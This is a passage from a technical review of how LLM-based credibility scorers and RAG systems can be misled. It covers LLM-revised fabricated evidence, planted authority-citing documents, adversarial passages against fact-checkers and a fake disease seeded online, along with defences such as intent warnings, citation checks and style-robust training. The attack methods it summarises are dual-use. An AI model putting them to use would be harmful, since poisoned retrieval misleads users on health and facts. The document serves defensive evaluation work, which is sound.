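| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

If a rating above 3 counts as acceptance, GPT-5 accepted 4.7% of the hard false claims without evidence and 74.4% with evidence revised three times. Its average rating for easy claims, which are plainly false, rose from 1.19 to 2.86. A single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

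Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93% on average. Percentages exaggerate changes on this scale because it starts at 1. GPT-5's average for hard claims roughly doubled, but it is fairer to say that it moved from 24% to 73% of the way up the scale, which is still a very large change.

Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous. Its ratings of unsupported claims were about the same with reasoning on or off, but after three revisions the two ratings differed by 0.69 points. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model gives more weight to whether the supplied text is coherent than to what it learned in training. The comparison involves only one model, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

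The subject of the claim also mattered. GPT-5's average for hard claims with evidence was 3.21 in health and 4.08 in sport. The researchers attribute such gaps to safety training, which concentrates on health. Alternatively, the models may know more about medicine than about particular matches. In either case, a scorer that passes a test on health claims may do worse on other subjects.

The effect also appeared with existing misinformation. GPT-5's average belief in 250 false items from 16 published datasets rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five rounds of revision. GPT-4.1 could recognise all of these items as false. In a separate test, GPT-5's practical advice changed in 29% of 800 cases. The researchers chose only cases where the evidence had already misled GPT-5 about the claim, so 29% isn't the rate for false claims in general.

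Two experts in misinformation also rated 200 pieces of the evidence without using a search engine. Their average rating was 3.79 out of 5, and they judged 89.5% of the pieces credible. "Credible" included a rating of 3, which the guidelines describe as "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing". For the models, a belief of 3 counted as rejecting the claim, so the experts' 89.5% would presumably have been lower under the models' rule.

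GPT-5 rated the invented evidence, without the claim, at 4.10 on average. This is the study's closest result to a passage credibility score, and it is high enough that it might worry someone building a retrieval system. The only comparison was with fabricated evidence from an earlier method, which scored 3.27. GPT-5 did not rate genuine reports of the same length, so it is unknown whether it can tell them from invented ones.

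### Style, content and amount of text

The first drafts read like social media comments, averaged 23 words, and slightly lowered GPT-5's belief. The first revision raised it by almost two points. After three revisions, the average length was 51 words, the share of pieces that mentioned a date or time had risen from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five major news outlets had risen from 0.8% to 26.5%. The last figure excludes other outlets, so it probably understates how many pieces named a source.

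One example concerns a false claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones in Latin America. The first draft is a remark from someone surprised to hear it. By the third revision, the text is longer and more sober, and it describes a segment on Chile's national broadcaster in which astronomers explain the risk.

The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise in belief came from style, content or length. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because three first drafts added almost 70 words and lowered GPT-5's belief. To separate style from content, a tester could turn the final evidence back into a social media comment that keeps the broadcaster and the astronomers, and could also rewrite the first drafts as news without adding any facts.

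All 4,800 claims were false, so the test also doesn't show how the models would rate true ones. The prompt asked the models to judge each claim on the evidence provided, and a reader following that instruction should believe a claim more when the evidence supports it. A model that moved from 1.94 to 3.91 for false claims might move from 3 to 4.9 for true ones with genuine evidence. It would then still rank most true claims above most false ones, although a fixed threshold would let many false claims through.

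### Warnings about intent

Wan and colleagues also tested a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and a piece of evidence and describes what the evidence seems meant to make people believe. The system puts this description in front of the evidence as a warning before the first model gives its rating. These are GPT-5's results for hard claims, with evidence revised three times.

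| Analyst | GPT-5's average belief | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 3.37 | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 59.5% |

The evidence had raised GPT-5's belief by 1.97 points, and warnings from GPT-4.1 reversed 1.10 points (56%) of that increase. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and the researchers think a model may be especially good at recognising patterns like its own. Someone building a retrieval system can't count on having the same model that wrote the false passages, so the 27% and 20% reversals from the other two analysts may better indicate how well the defence would work in use.

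The obvious drawback is an extra model call for every piece of evidence. False alarms could be a bigger problem, but the study has no figures for them because every claim was false. The analyst was instructed to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, so it could also flag genuine evidence for a true claim.

The researchers' check that models can detect intent has the same weakness, because it used only fabricated evidence. GPT-5 correctly classified about 99% of the pieces as supporting their claims, directly or indirectly, but it would presumably classify a real trial the same way. Two experts found 75% of a sample of warnings helpful, but those warnings were also all about fabricated evidence.

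If the warnings lowered belief in true claims as much as in false ones, the order of the scores would stay the same and so would the AUC. The defence would then work like a higher threshold, which takes no effort to set. A tester can check this by running the analyst on true claims with genuine evidence and comparing the drop in belief with the drop for false claims.

### Single documents that claim authority

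Other studies skip the rating and look at the answer a RAG system gives. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, a method that plants one false document per question. The document cites an authoritative institution and a recent date in support of the wrong answer. Six models gave the planted answer 74% to 90% of the time on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five retrieved documents per question. The researchers didn't test a credibility scorer.

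The most useful result for someone building a scorer comes from a smaller experiment that resembles a paired edit. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. They replaced the right answer in real documents with a wrong one, then made a second version of each false document with added claims of authority. Correct documents made up half to three-quarters of those the models saw. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer.

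| Model | Half correct: plain → with authority | Three-quarters correct: plain → with authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% → 71.7% | 7.6% → 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% → 55.4% | 16.8% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% → 55.5% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

GPT-4o almost never followed the plainly written false document when given three correct documents for each false one. When claims of authority were added to the false document, GPT-4o followed it nearly half the time, even though the correct documents and probably what it had learned in training contradicted it.

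This fits the preference for fake citations that Ye and colleagues found in some model judges, but authority may not explain the whole difference. The added text also gave a recent date, and preferring the newer of two conflicting documents is often sensible. It probably also repeated the wrong answer. The plain versions may have been easy to doubt, as passages with one fact swapped often are.

Two existing defences reduced the share of planted answers, which averaged 82% across models and datasets without them. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the documents support an answer, lowered the average to 42%. AstuteRAG, which compares the documents with information the model learned in training, lowered it to 33%, but it depends on that training having covered the subject.

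### Retrieval-based fact-checking

Fact-checking systems look for material on both sides of a claim, which might make them more resistant to invented evidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ADMIT*, using 100 claims from each of four datasets on general knowledge, science, health and climate. Each system retrieved passages about a claim, and a language model decided whether they supported or refuted it. The researchers planted one to five false passages per claim. The main measure was how often the verdict flipped, not counting changes to "not enough information".

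The headline result is an average success rate of 86% across 11 models. That figure seems to come mainly from runs with five planted passages and a context that held only five, which left almost no genuine evidence. GPT-4o's results with ten retrieved passages are more informative.

| Dataset | One passage, earlier method | One passage, ADMIT | Five passages, ADMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general) | 10% | 44% | 63% |
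| HealthVer (health) | 15% | 21% | 59% |
| SciFact (science) | 27% | 48% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 24% | 40% | 67% |

The first column shows false passages that a language model wrote without repeated revision, and the second shows passages revised against a stand-in for the fact-checker. On FEVER, revision more than quadrupled the success rate. A builder who tests a scorer only with unrevised falsehoods, like those in the CrAM experiments, could badly underestimate what a determined writer can do.

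Wu and colleagues also tried several defences, including FakeWatch, a fake-news detector built on a language model and trained on news articles. FakeWatch is the only component in the study that resembles a trained credibility scorer, and it classified nearly all the planted passages as real. The researchers attributed this to the passages' journalistic tone and their mixture of truth and falsehood.

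That explanation is plausible, but the detector was trained on news and tested on passages about science and medicine, so unfamiliar subjects could account for some of the failure. As with restyled articles, the acceptance rate for false passages also means little without the rate for genuine ones.

Measuring how predictable the wording was or how much the passages overlapped also failed to separate planted text from genuine text. Having the model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote often made the results worse. Grouping the passages and giving each group a confidence score worked better, though some false passages still succeeded. Attacks on a system that ran its own searches and could rephrase them also succeeded 88% to 94% of the time at the higher levels of planting.

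The experiments used only text. The researchers acknowledge that working fact-checkers can also use the publisher, the source and the date, but *ADMIT* does not estimate how much these would help.

### Real and generated health documents

Language models wrote most of these false passages, so it is unclear whether real misleading pages do as much harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 49 health questions from the TREC misinformation tracks. They used 422 helpful and 296 harmful web documents, as judged by human assessors, and 2,532 misleading documents that language models had generated for an earlier study.

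They gave documents directly to the answering model, with no credibility scorer in between, and again measured the final answer, using another model to check whether it agreed with medical consensus. On the 2021 questions, which cover general health, GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time without documents and 98.2% with one helpful document.

Documents that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer did the most damage to GPT-4.1 on both sets of questions, more than the real harmful pages. Their invented support may be one reason, but they also address the exact question, while a real page may stray from it or mention the false claim only in passing. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

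Generated documents make a harder test than a sample of existing web pages, but a builder needs both, because the existing pages show how the scorer performs on misinformation already in circulation. Answers could remain accurate when helpful documents accompanied the misleading ones, so a test with a single false document probably overstates the harm in an ordinary retrieval pool.

The models also resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about other health topics, which Amirshahi and colleagues attribute to training after the initial learning stage. This difference, like the gap between health and sport in *The Facade of Truth*, is a reason to report results by subject. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 2021 questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the user's wording assumed the wrong answer, so a tester should word the question the same way for every version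 of a passage.

### What looking up a citation catches

A system that looks up citations can sometimes catch an invented trial. It first searches for the source, then reads it to see whether it supports the claim.

| What the passage relies on | Does the source exist? | Does the source say this? |
|---|---|---|
| A study that nobody published | Caught | No source to read |
| A real study with a different finding | Missed | Caught |
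| A fake study that someone has put online | Missed | Missed |
| A real study that the journal has withdrawn | Missed | Missed, unless the system looks for withdrawals |
| Unnamed experts or an unpublished report | Nothing to look up | Nothing to look up |

Checking that a source supports a claim takes more work than checking that the source exists. A passage falsely claiming that antibiotics help with colds might cite a real trial in which they helped people with bacterial pneumonia. The trial's title mentions antibiotics and respiratory infections, and its figures may match the passage exactly. Only a check that compares the patients in the trial with those in the claim would catch the error.

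The last row of the table may show the largest gap. The evidence about the eclipse names a broadcaster but gives no programme or date. The model that reviewed it during the revisions reported that it couldn't verify the statements without the segment. An honest journalist can also quote a broadcast or interview that isn't online, so failure to find the source is only weak evidence of invention.

A builder has to decide how to score passages that cite nothing that can be looked up. Suppose 40 of 100 false passages and 30 of 100 true ones are of this kind. Of the other 60 false passages, 35 cite missing sources, 15 cite real sources that don't support their claims, and 10 cite fake or withdrawn studies. The system confirms the citations in the other 70 true passages.

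| Treatment of passages with nothing to look up | False passages stopped | True passages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a failed check | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Left to the rest of the scorer | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The first option rejects the pharmacist's blog post. The second lets a dishonest writer avoid the check simply by leaving out the reference, which weakens the advantage of verified citations being harder to fake. A compromise is to record three results (confirmed, failed and nothing to check) and cap the score in the third case. The passage can then stay in the pool, but a mention of unnamed experts can't push it to the top.

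*One Shot Dominance* similarly recommends that systems judge evidence by where it comes from, not by the authority a document claims, and compare new claims with trusted sources. The paper doesn't test this advice against its own documents.

### An invented disease with real preprints

Fake studies have also been posted on the web, outside experiments on planted passages. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to screen use, to show how language models take up information from the web. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (studies posted without peer review) in early 2024.

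The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the main author's name means "the Lying Loser", that the methods section called the whole paper made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot had called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini had attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT had told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the condition, while others only described discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbot first suggested ordinary causes and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

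The case is evidence that chatbots presented the invented disease as real. No classifier scored the preprints, and nobody compared them with versions that looked less academic, so the case can't show that their format was responsible. The blog posts may also have contributed. Because the team had made up the disease's name, a search for it would at first have found little except their own material.

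The case is more directly useful for citation look-up. While the preprints were online, they would have passed checks that the source existed and that it described the condition. To reject them, a system would have had to read as far as the warning in the methods section and act on it.

The preprint server has since removed both papers, so looking them up should now fail. But Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a peer-reviewed journal article had already cited one of them and listed bixonimania as an emerging condition. A passage that cites the journal article could still pass unless the checker follows the article's reference back to the missing preprint.

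## Retraining the scorer to discount style

Looking up citations can catch some invented studies, but it does not help when a scorer gives a sound blog post a low score because of its chatty tone. Fixing that requires changing the scorer itself. Style-robust training gives the scorer the same text in several styles and penalises it when its scores differ. The best-documented method of this kind is SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their test on restyled news.

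### SheepDog's three losses

SheepDog starts with RoBERTa and a set of news articles labelled true or false. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in an objective or neutral tone typical of reliable outlets and once in a sensational or emotional tone typical of unreliable ones. Every article gets both rewrites, whether it is true or false, so tone doesn't predict the label among the rewrites.

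RoBERTa reads the original and the two rewrites and gives each a probability of being true. Training minimises the sum of three losses, with equal weights:

$$L = L_{style} + L_{news} + L_{attr}$$

$L_{news}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which penalises a wrong verdict on the original article. $L_{style}$ penalises differences between the verdict on the original, $P$, and the verdicts on the reliable-sounding rewrite, $P_R$, and the unreliable-sounding one, $P_U$:

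$$L_{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_R) + D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_U)\bigr], \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, is 0 when two verdicts are identical and grows as they differ more. It isn't symmetric, and this formula uses the original's verdict as the reference, though the paper's notation doesn't specify which verdict to use.

Take passage F, the false forum post that recommends antibiotics for every cold, and suppose the scorer returns these probabilities.

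| Version | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reliable-sounding rewrite | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unreliable-sounding rewrite | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The divergence is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.335$ for the reliable-sounding rewrite and $0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044$ for the other. The style loss is their average, 0.19. Nearly all of it comes from the reliable-sounding rewrite, which changed the verdict.

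The style loss on its own is not enough to train a scorer. It would be 0 for a scorer that gave every text a 50% chance of being true, and also for one that gave all three versions of the false forum post an 80% chance. The classification loss is high for the second scorer. It is 1.61 when the probability of "false" is 0.2, compared with 0.22 when that probability is 0.8.

$L_{attr}$ trains RoBERTa to predict the reasons an article is false. GPT-3.5 labels each false training article with one or more of four reasons: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion. True articles never get a reason, so the task largely repeats the true-or-false label. Wu and colleagues call the reasons content-focused, but readers often recognise biased opinion by its tone, and nobody can confirm a conflict with reputable sources from the article alone.

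A builder could skip the style loss and add the rewrites to the training set as labelled examples. That would weaken the link between tone and truth but not remove it. If 80% of true articles and 20% of false ones start out sober, adding one sober and one sensational copy of each changes the shares to 60% and 40%. True texts would still be 1.5 times as likely as false ones to be sober, down from 4 times. The style loss directly discourages the scorer from using the link that remains.

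The style loss can also do harm when a rewrite changes a claim, as some of GPT-3.5's did. If a rewrite softens "cures" to "may help", the loss trains the scorer to ignore the difference.

### Results on restyled news

Adversarial set A contains false articles that imitate CNN and true ones that imitate the *National Enquirer*. The table gives macro-F1 on this set for RoBERTa with ordinary training, for SheepDog, and for SheepDog with one component removed.

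| Dataset | RoBERTa | SheepDog | Without rewrites | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 76.17 | 80.99 | 76.71 | 80.73 |
| GossipCop | 71.00 | 74.45 | 70.98 | 73.74 |
| LUN | 52.47 | 85.63 | 53.27 | 84.83 |

The rewrites account for almost all of the gain, and predicting reasons adds less than a point on any dataset. On LUN, the choice of tabloid changes SheepDog's score by only about 2 points, compared with 16 for RoBERTa.

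Accuracy on unaltered articles didn't fall. SheepDog scored 88.44% on PolitiFact against RoBERTa's 88.00%, 75.77% on GossipCop against 74.14%, and 93.05% on LUN against 82.53%. The cause of the large gain on LUN is unclear because Wu and colleagues ran the ablation only on restyled articles.

Restyling still lowers SheepDog's F1 by 7.4 points on both LUN and PolitiFact (set A compared with unaltered articles). RoBERTa lost 29.7 points on LUN and 11.2 on PolitiFact, so retraining cut the loss by three-quarters on LUN but only by a third on PolitiFact. The PolitiFact test has 90 articles, so SheepDog's gain of 4.8 points there amounts to about four articles.

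Removing the rewrites also removes the style loss, so the ablation can't show whether the extra text or the penalty produced the gain. UDA, another method in the comparison, gives some evidence. It also penalises differing verdicts, but it makes its copies by translating the text into another language and back. On LUN it raised BERT's score from 56.4 to 62.2, whereas SheepDog built on BERT reached 80.4. A consistency penalty apparently needs copies that differ a lot in style.

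The choice of training styles also matters. SheepDog scored about 86 on LUN when "sensational" was the only unreliable tone in training, but about 77 when the only one was "emotionally triggering". The true articles in the test imitate a tabloid, whose style is probably closer to sensational prose. A scorer may therefore learn to discount the specific styles it was trained on more than style in general.

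Adding the rewrites to the training data helped a larger model, LLaMA2-13B, but still left it worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data. Its F1 on the restyled LUN articles was 34.3 after training on the original articles alone and 42.2 with the rewrites added.

### Searching for harder styles

A fixed list of four tones is a weakness if the choice of training styles matters. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for styles that confuse the current scorer. The method, AdStyle, runs for ten rounds. In each round, the model proposes 30 rewriting instructions based on how well earlier ones worked. The system tries each on 30 training articles and keeps three that confuse the scorer, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.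 It then rewrites the whole training set with those three and trains the scorer on the originals and the rewrites.

An instruction confuses the scorer if it brings the AUC close to 0.5, which is chance level. Park and colleagues avoid instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because they take reversed verdicts as a sign that the rewriting has changed the content. The search found tones a person might not think to try, such as an apocalyptic tone with surreal elements.

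| Dataset | Ordinary training | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| GossipCop | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Constraint (COVID-19 posts) | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

The AUCs here are averages over four test sets, each in the style of one newspaper. AdStyle's advantage over SheepDog is largest when labels are scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training data, AdStyle scored 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653. Most of the benefit comes from telling the model how earlier instructions performed. Without that feedback, the PolitiFact average falls from 0.940 to 0.883, while choosing three of the proposed instructions at random lowers it only to 0.930.

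The test is easier than set A because each test set appears to put true and false articles in the same newspaper's style, so tone can't make a false article look better than a true one. A builder should repeat the comparison with the styles reversed before running ten rounds of rewriting.

### One generator on both sides

GPT-3.5 wrote both SheepDog's training rewrites and the restyled articles used to test it, so SheepDog might have learned to discount patterns specific to GPT-3.5's writing rather than style in general. AdStyle's main results have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's sensational and emotional rewrites may be unusually alike, which would make them easy to learn.

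Testing the scorer on text from a generator not used in training would show whether what it learned applies to more than one model's prose. If the gain shrank on that text, the published figures would overstate the protection against other models that writers might use.

Two partial tests are encouraging. Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA2-13B in training but still tested on GPT-3.5's articles. F1 on LUN fell from 85.6 to 81.9, which was still 29 points above ordinary training. Park and colleagues instead changed the test data, using Google's Gemini-Pro to restyle PolitiFact.

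| Training | AUC, GPT-3.5 rewrites | AUC, Gemini-Pro rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.912 |

Both methods kept their advantage over ordinary training. The 0.02 gap between them on Gemini's rewrites could well be chance, because the test had only about 155 articles. Gemini imitated the same four newspapers, so this test changed the generator but not the styles.

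Tahmasebi and colleagues got a much worse result after rewriting the GossipCop test articles in a neutral tone. SheepDog accepted only 7% of the true ones, and its macro-F1 was 39.6. Its own training includes neutral rewrites, so it seems not to transfer from one writer's neutral prose to another's. But it lost only 6.4 points when true articles were rewritten to be negative and false ones positive, which is hard to reconcile with the poor result on neutral rewrites. Another row of the same table lists a classifier with 100% precision on both classes and 70% accuracy on PolitiFact, which is impossible. The finding needs replication, which would take a builder an afternoon.

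A test on unseen generators should also include text written by people. A hoax that a person wrote in sober prose lacks the traces of machine rewriting, and none of these experiments restyled articles by hand.

### Hiding style from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training attacks the problem inside the model. An encoder turns the passage into a vector, and two classifiers read it. One predicts whether the passage is true and the other predicts its style. The style classifier tries to succeed, while training pushes the encoder to make it fail:

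$$L_{encoder} = L_{news} - \lambda L_{tone}$$

Here $L_{tone}$ is the style classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training removes style information from the encoder's output. This method needs only style labels, which are easy to obtain, and no rewritten passages.

The method works less well when style and truth are correlated in the training data. Suppose again that 80% of true passages and 20% of false ones are sober. If an encoder captured truth perfectly, the style classifier could guess tone correctly 80% of the time from the verdict alone. To bring that down to 50%, the encoder has to discard information about truth. Balancing the styles within each class removes the conflict, most simply by writing each passage in both styles, as SheepDog does. The method therefore probably saves less work than it seems to.

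None of the studies in this section applied domain-adversarial training to restyled passages, so no figure is comparable with SheepDog's. Results for related methods are discouraging, because protection against one shortcut doesn't seem to carry over to another. The three bias-resistant detectors that Wan and colleagues tested in *Truth over Tricks* did far worse than guessing. Park and colleagues tested two more on restyled PolitiFact articles. One, which trains against a paraphraser that learns to evade it, had an AUC of 0.857, about the same as ordinary training. The other, which removes bias linked to the people and places in an article, had an AUC of 0.813.

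### Removing style before scoring

A builder can also rewrite every passage into one plain style, both in training and before scoring, without changing the training method. Wan and colleagues tried this with paraphrases, summaries and neutral versions. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets. In the first three rows, the feature's link to the label reverses in the test. In the last row, the model mostly failed to imitate authors of different ages, so a classifier had little to exploit.

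| Feature | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but these percentages overstate the gain because the starting accuracies were so low. Rewriting raised DeBERTa's accuracy from near zero to roughly 50%, the level of random guessing and far below its usual 80%. The classifier no longer followed tone to the wrong answer, but it still hadn't learned much about truth, because tone had been such an easy cue in training. In the last row, where there is no strong shortcut to remove, rewriting lowers accuracy by two to five points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may subtly alter whether a text is true.

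Tahmasebi and colleagues' method, AdSent, makes every article neutral in sentiment and fine-tunes LLaMA-3.1-8B on the result. Its macro-F1 on neutral test articles was 87.8 for PolitiFact and 78.3 for GossipCop. It also beat SheepDog by 4.5 to 5.4 points on all four of SheepDog's restyled PolitiFact sets, although it had never trained on newspaper imitations. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that resistance to changes in sentiment carries over to changes in style.

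Part of the advantage may come from the model. LLaMA-3.1-8B is dozens of times larger than the RoBERTa in SheepDog, and the comparison doesn't include a LLaMA fine-tuned on the original articles. The test also uses the same 90 articles, so a 5-point difference is only four or five verdicts. A builder interested in the approach could test this by training the same model with and without neutral rewriting.

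In *FactGuard*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say it is uncertain whether style augmentation helps against unseen styles. They have a language model extract each article's topic and main events and comment on anything that contradicts common sense. A smaller classifier reads this output along with the original article, so tone can still affect the verdict. A stricter design would give the classifier only the extracted events, but might lose a qualification such as "in mice".

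All these methods need at least one model call per passage while the user waits, unless the builder rewrites the whole collection in advance. SheepDog uses rewrites only during training.

### Warning a model judge

A prompted scorer has no training set to rebalance, but its builder can change the instructions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models 500 pairs of answers to factual questions and asked them to pick the correct one. Another model had added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. The right answers stayed plain. (In companion tests on confident wording and formatting, the right answers also got hesitant phrasing or lost their layout.)

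| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning about the bias | Trained critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |

With the warning, the judge is told before it starts that it may favour answers with signs of authority. With the trained critic, a separate 8-billion-parameter model comments on the judge's first verdict. In self-critique, the judge comments on that verdict itself. A second verdict follows either critique.

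The early warning worked best for every judge. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong with the standard prompt, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. During self-critique, the model typically correctly labelled the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its first verdict unbiased. Yin and colleagues think the warning helps because the judge discounts the citation before reaching a verdict.

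The warning has to name the cue, so the builder must already know what the scorer favours. Paired edits are a good way to find out. Self-critique that mentioned only "any systematic bias" got Claude Opus 4.6 to 80.8%, two points above the standard prompt. Fine-tuning a correction instead may not work on new biases. The trained critic had learned from four other biases, and on the three new ones it lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations of judge and bias.

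Only wrong answers carried citations in the test, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. Nobody knows how much the warning would lower the rating of a true passage with genuine references. *The Facade of Truth* left the same question open for its warnings about deceptive intent. A builder can measure this effect by adding real citations to the right answers in half the pairs.

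The main results also omit the judges' accuracy on the same pairs without citations, so some of the errors under the standard prompt may have nothing to do with authority. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a 2022 collection about common misconceptions, and a large model has probably learned the answers. A warning can make a judge use that knowledge, but it may help less when the judge doesn't know the answer.

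### What the scorer uses instead

A scorer that ignores tone has to rely on some other feature of the passage. SheepDog's style loss allows any feature that rewriting leaves unchanged.

Rewriting the style of an article, such as one about a celebrity divorce, leaves its topic and the names in it unchanged, so topic predicts the label as well as it did before. How much a classifier relies on topic depends on the dataset. When Wan and colleagues reversed the link between topic and label, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1% on the Tianchi dataset, but only from 100% to 94.3% on PolitiFact.

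The scorer may also use the predictability of the wording as a shortcut. DeBERTa's accuracy on GossipCop fell from 79.1% to 25.6% when the link between predictability and an article's label was reversed, though the test probably had only 43 articles. Style-robust training may weaken this shortcut too, because rewriting changes the wording.

A scorer may also draw on facts from its pretraining. RoBERTa was pretrained on a great deal of text, some of which will bear on the news claims it scores. Factual knowledge is the best substitute for style, but reliance on it is hard to distinguish from reliance on topic. Wu and colleagues describe a false article claiming that cannabis oil treats cancer. Ordinary RoBERTa accepted two restyled versions, while SheepDog rejected all of them and cited false information in the article as the main reason. SheepDog could have drawn on facts about cannabis oil,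 or it could equally have learned that articles linking cannabis to cancer are usually hoaxes. Testing it on an accurate article about cannabis-based drugs for nausea during chemotherapy would help to distinguish the two, because only a scorer that relied on topic should reject that article.

Some evidence suggests that SheepDog learns features specific to its training dataset. Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact and tested it on unaltered LUN articles, where its macro-F1 was 66.3. When it is trained on LUN, its macro-F1 is 93.0. Both datasets are mainly about politics, so a scorer that had learned to recognise falsehood should have lost less. However, PolitiFact supplied only 360 training articles, compared with 6,000 from LUN, which may explain much of the difference.

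Three checks help to find what the scorer uses in place of style. Testing it on topics that were missing from training shows how much it relies on topic. Replacing names with neutral labels such as "a politician" shows whether the score depends on who is named. Changing the fact that makes a passage true or false is the most informative check, because if the score stays the same, the scorer isn't using that fact.

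### Two passages that differ in a dose

Consider two versions of a sentence from an advice page.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| True | Adults with a cold can take 1 g of paracetamol up to four times a day. |
| False | Adults with a cold can take 4 g of paracetamol up to four times a day. |

The first passage gives the usual daily maximum for adults, 4 g. The second gives it as 16 g, which can cause fatal liver damage. The two passages have the same tone, layout, length and topic, and both could cite the same health agency.

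Write $s(c, z)$ for the score of a passage with claims $c$ and style $z$. Perfect style-robust training guarantees that

$$s(c, z) = s(c, z') \quad \text{for all styles } z, z'$$

The score then depends only on the claims, so it is some function $g(c)$. The training does not determine whether $g(c)$ is higher for the 1 g claim than for the 4 g claim. A scorer that gave both sentences an 8 in every style would satisfy the condition.

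The difference has to come from knowledge. Suppose a scorer knows the right answer for a share $k$ of such pairs and guesses on the rest. If AUC here means the chance that the true version of a pair outranks the false one, then

$$\text{AUC} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

A scorer that has learned 60% of the doses gets an AUC of 0.80, and one that has learned none gets 0.50, however little restyling affects its scores. If a drug reference settles three-quarters of the doses the first scorer hasn't learned, $k$ rises to 0.9 and the AUC to 0.95. These figures assume that the scorer's memory and the reference are always correct.

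The closest published data come from Wan and colleagues' two sets of distorted answers, such as "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". On ordinary random splits of one set, DeBERTa got 97.8% and 96.0% right in two cases but 48.9% and 50.0% in two others. Differences in factual knowledge seem unlikely to explain the gap. DeBERTa may have used a surface cue in the first two cases and guessed in the others, though small training samples could also explain the low scores.

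Training on altered facts, as Hong and colleagues did with swapped names, goes further than restyling because it rewards the scorer for responding to content. A builder could combine the two methods by penalizing the scorer when it gives different scores to the same claim in different styles, and when it gives equal scores to a true sentence and its altered copy. But a scorer trained on 500 pairs of correct and altered doses mostly learns those 500 doses. It might also learn to give low scores to any passage that mentions a single dose of 4 g, which would catch the paracetamol error but wrongly reject accurate passages about medicines taken in that amount.

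Doses learned in training also go out of date. If a regulator later lowers a limit, the old advice becomes false, but a scorer that uses only the passage's text will still rate it as credible. The system needs to check such claims against a current reference, and should give the scorer's output little weight until it has.

### Matching the change to the failure

Each failure needs a different change, and training can't fix some of them. After any change, the builder should score unaltered passages again and count the results for true and false passages separately, since a scorer can become robust by rejecting everything.

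| Failure found | Change to make | Test to repeat |
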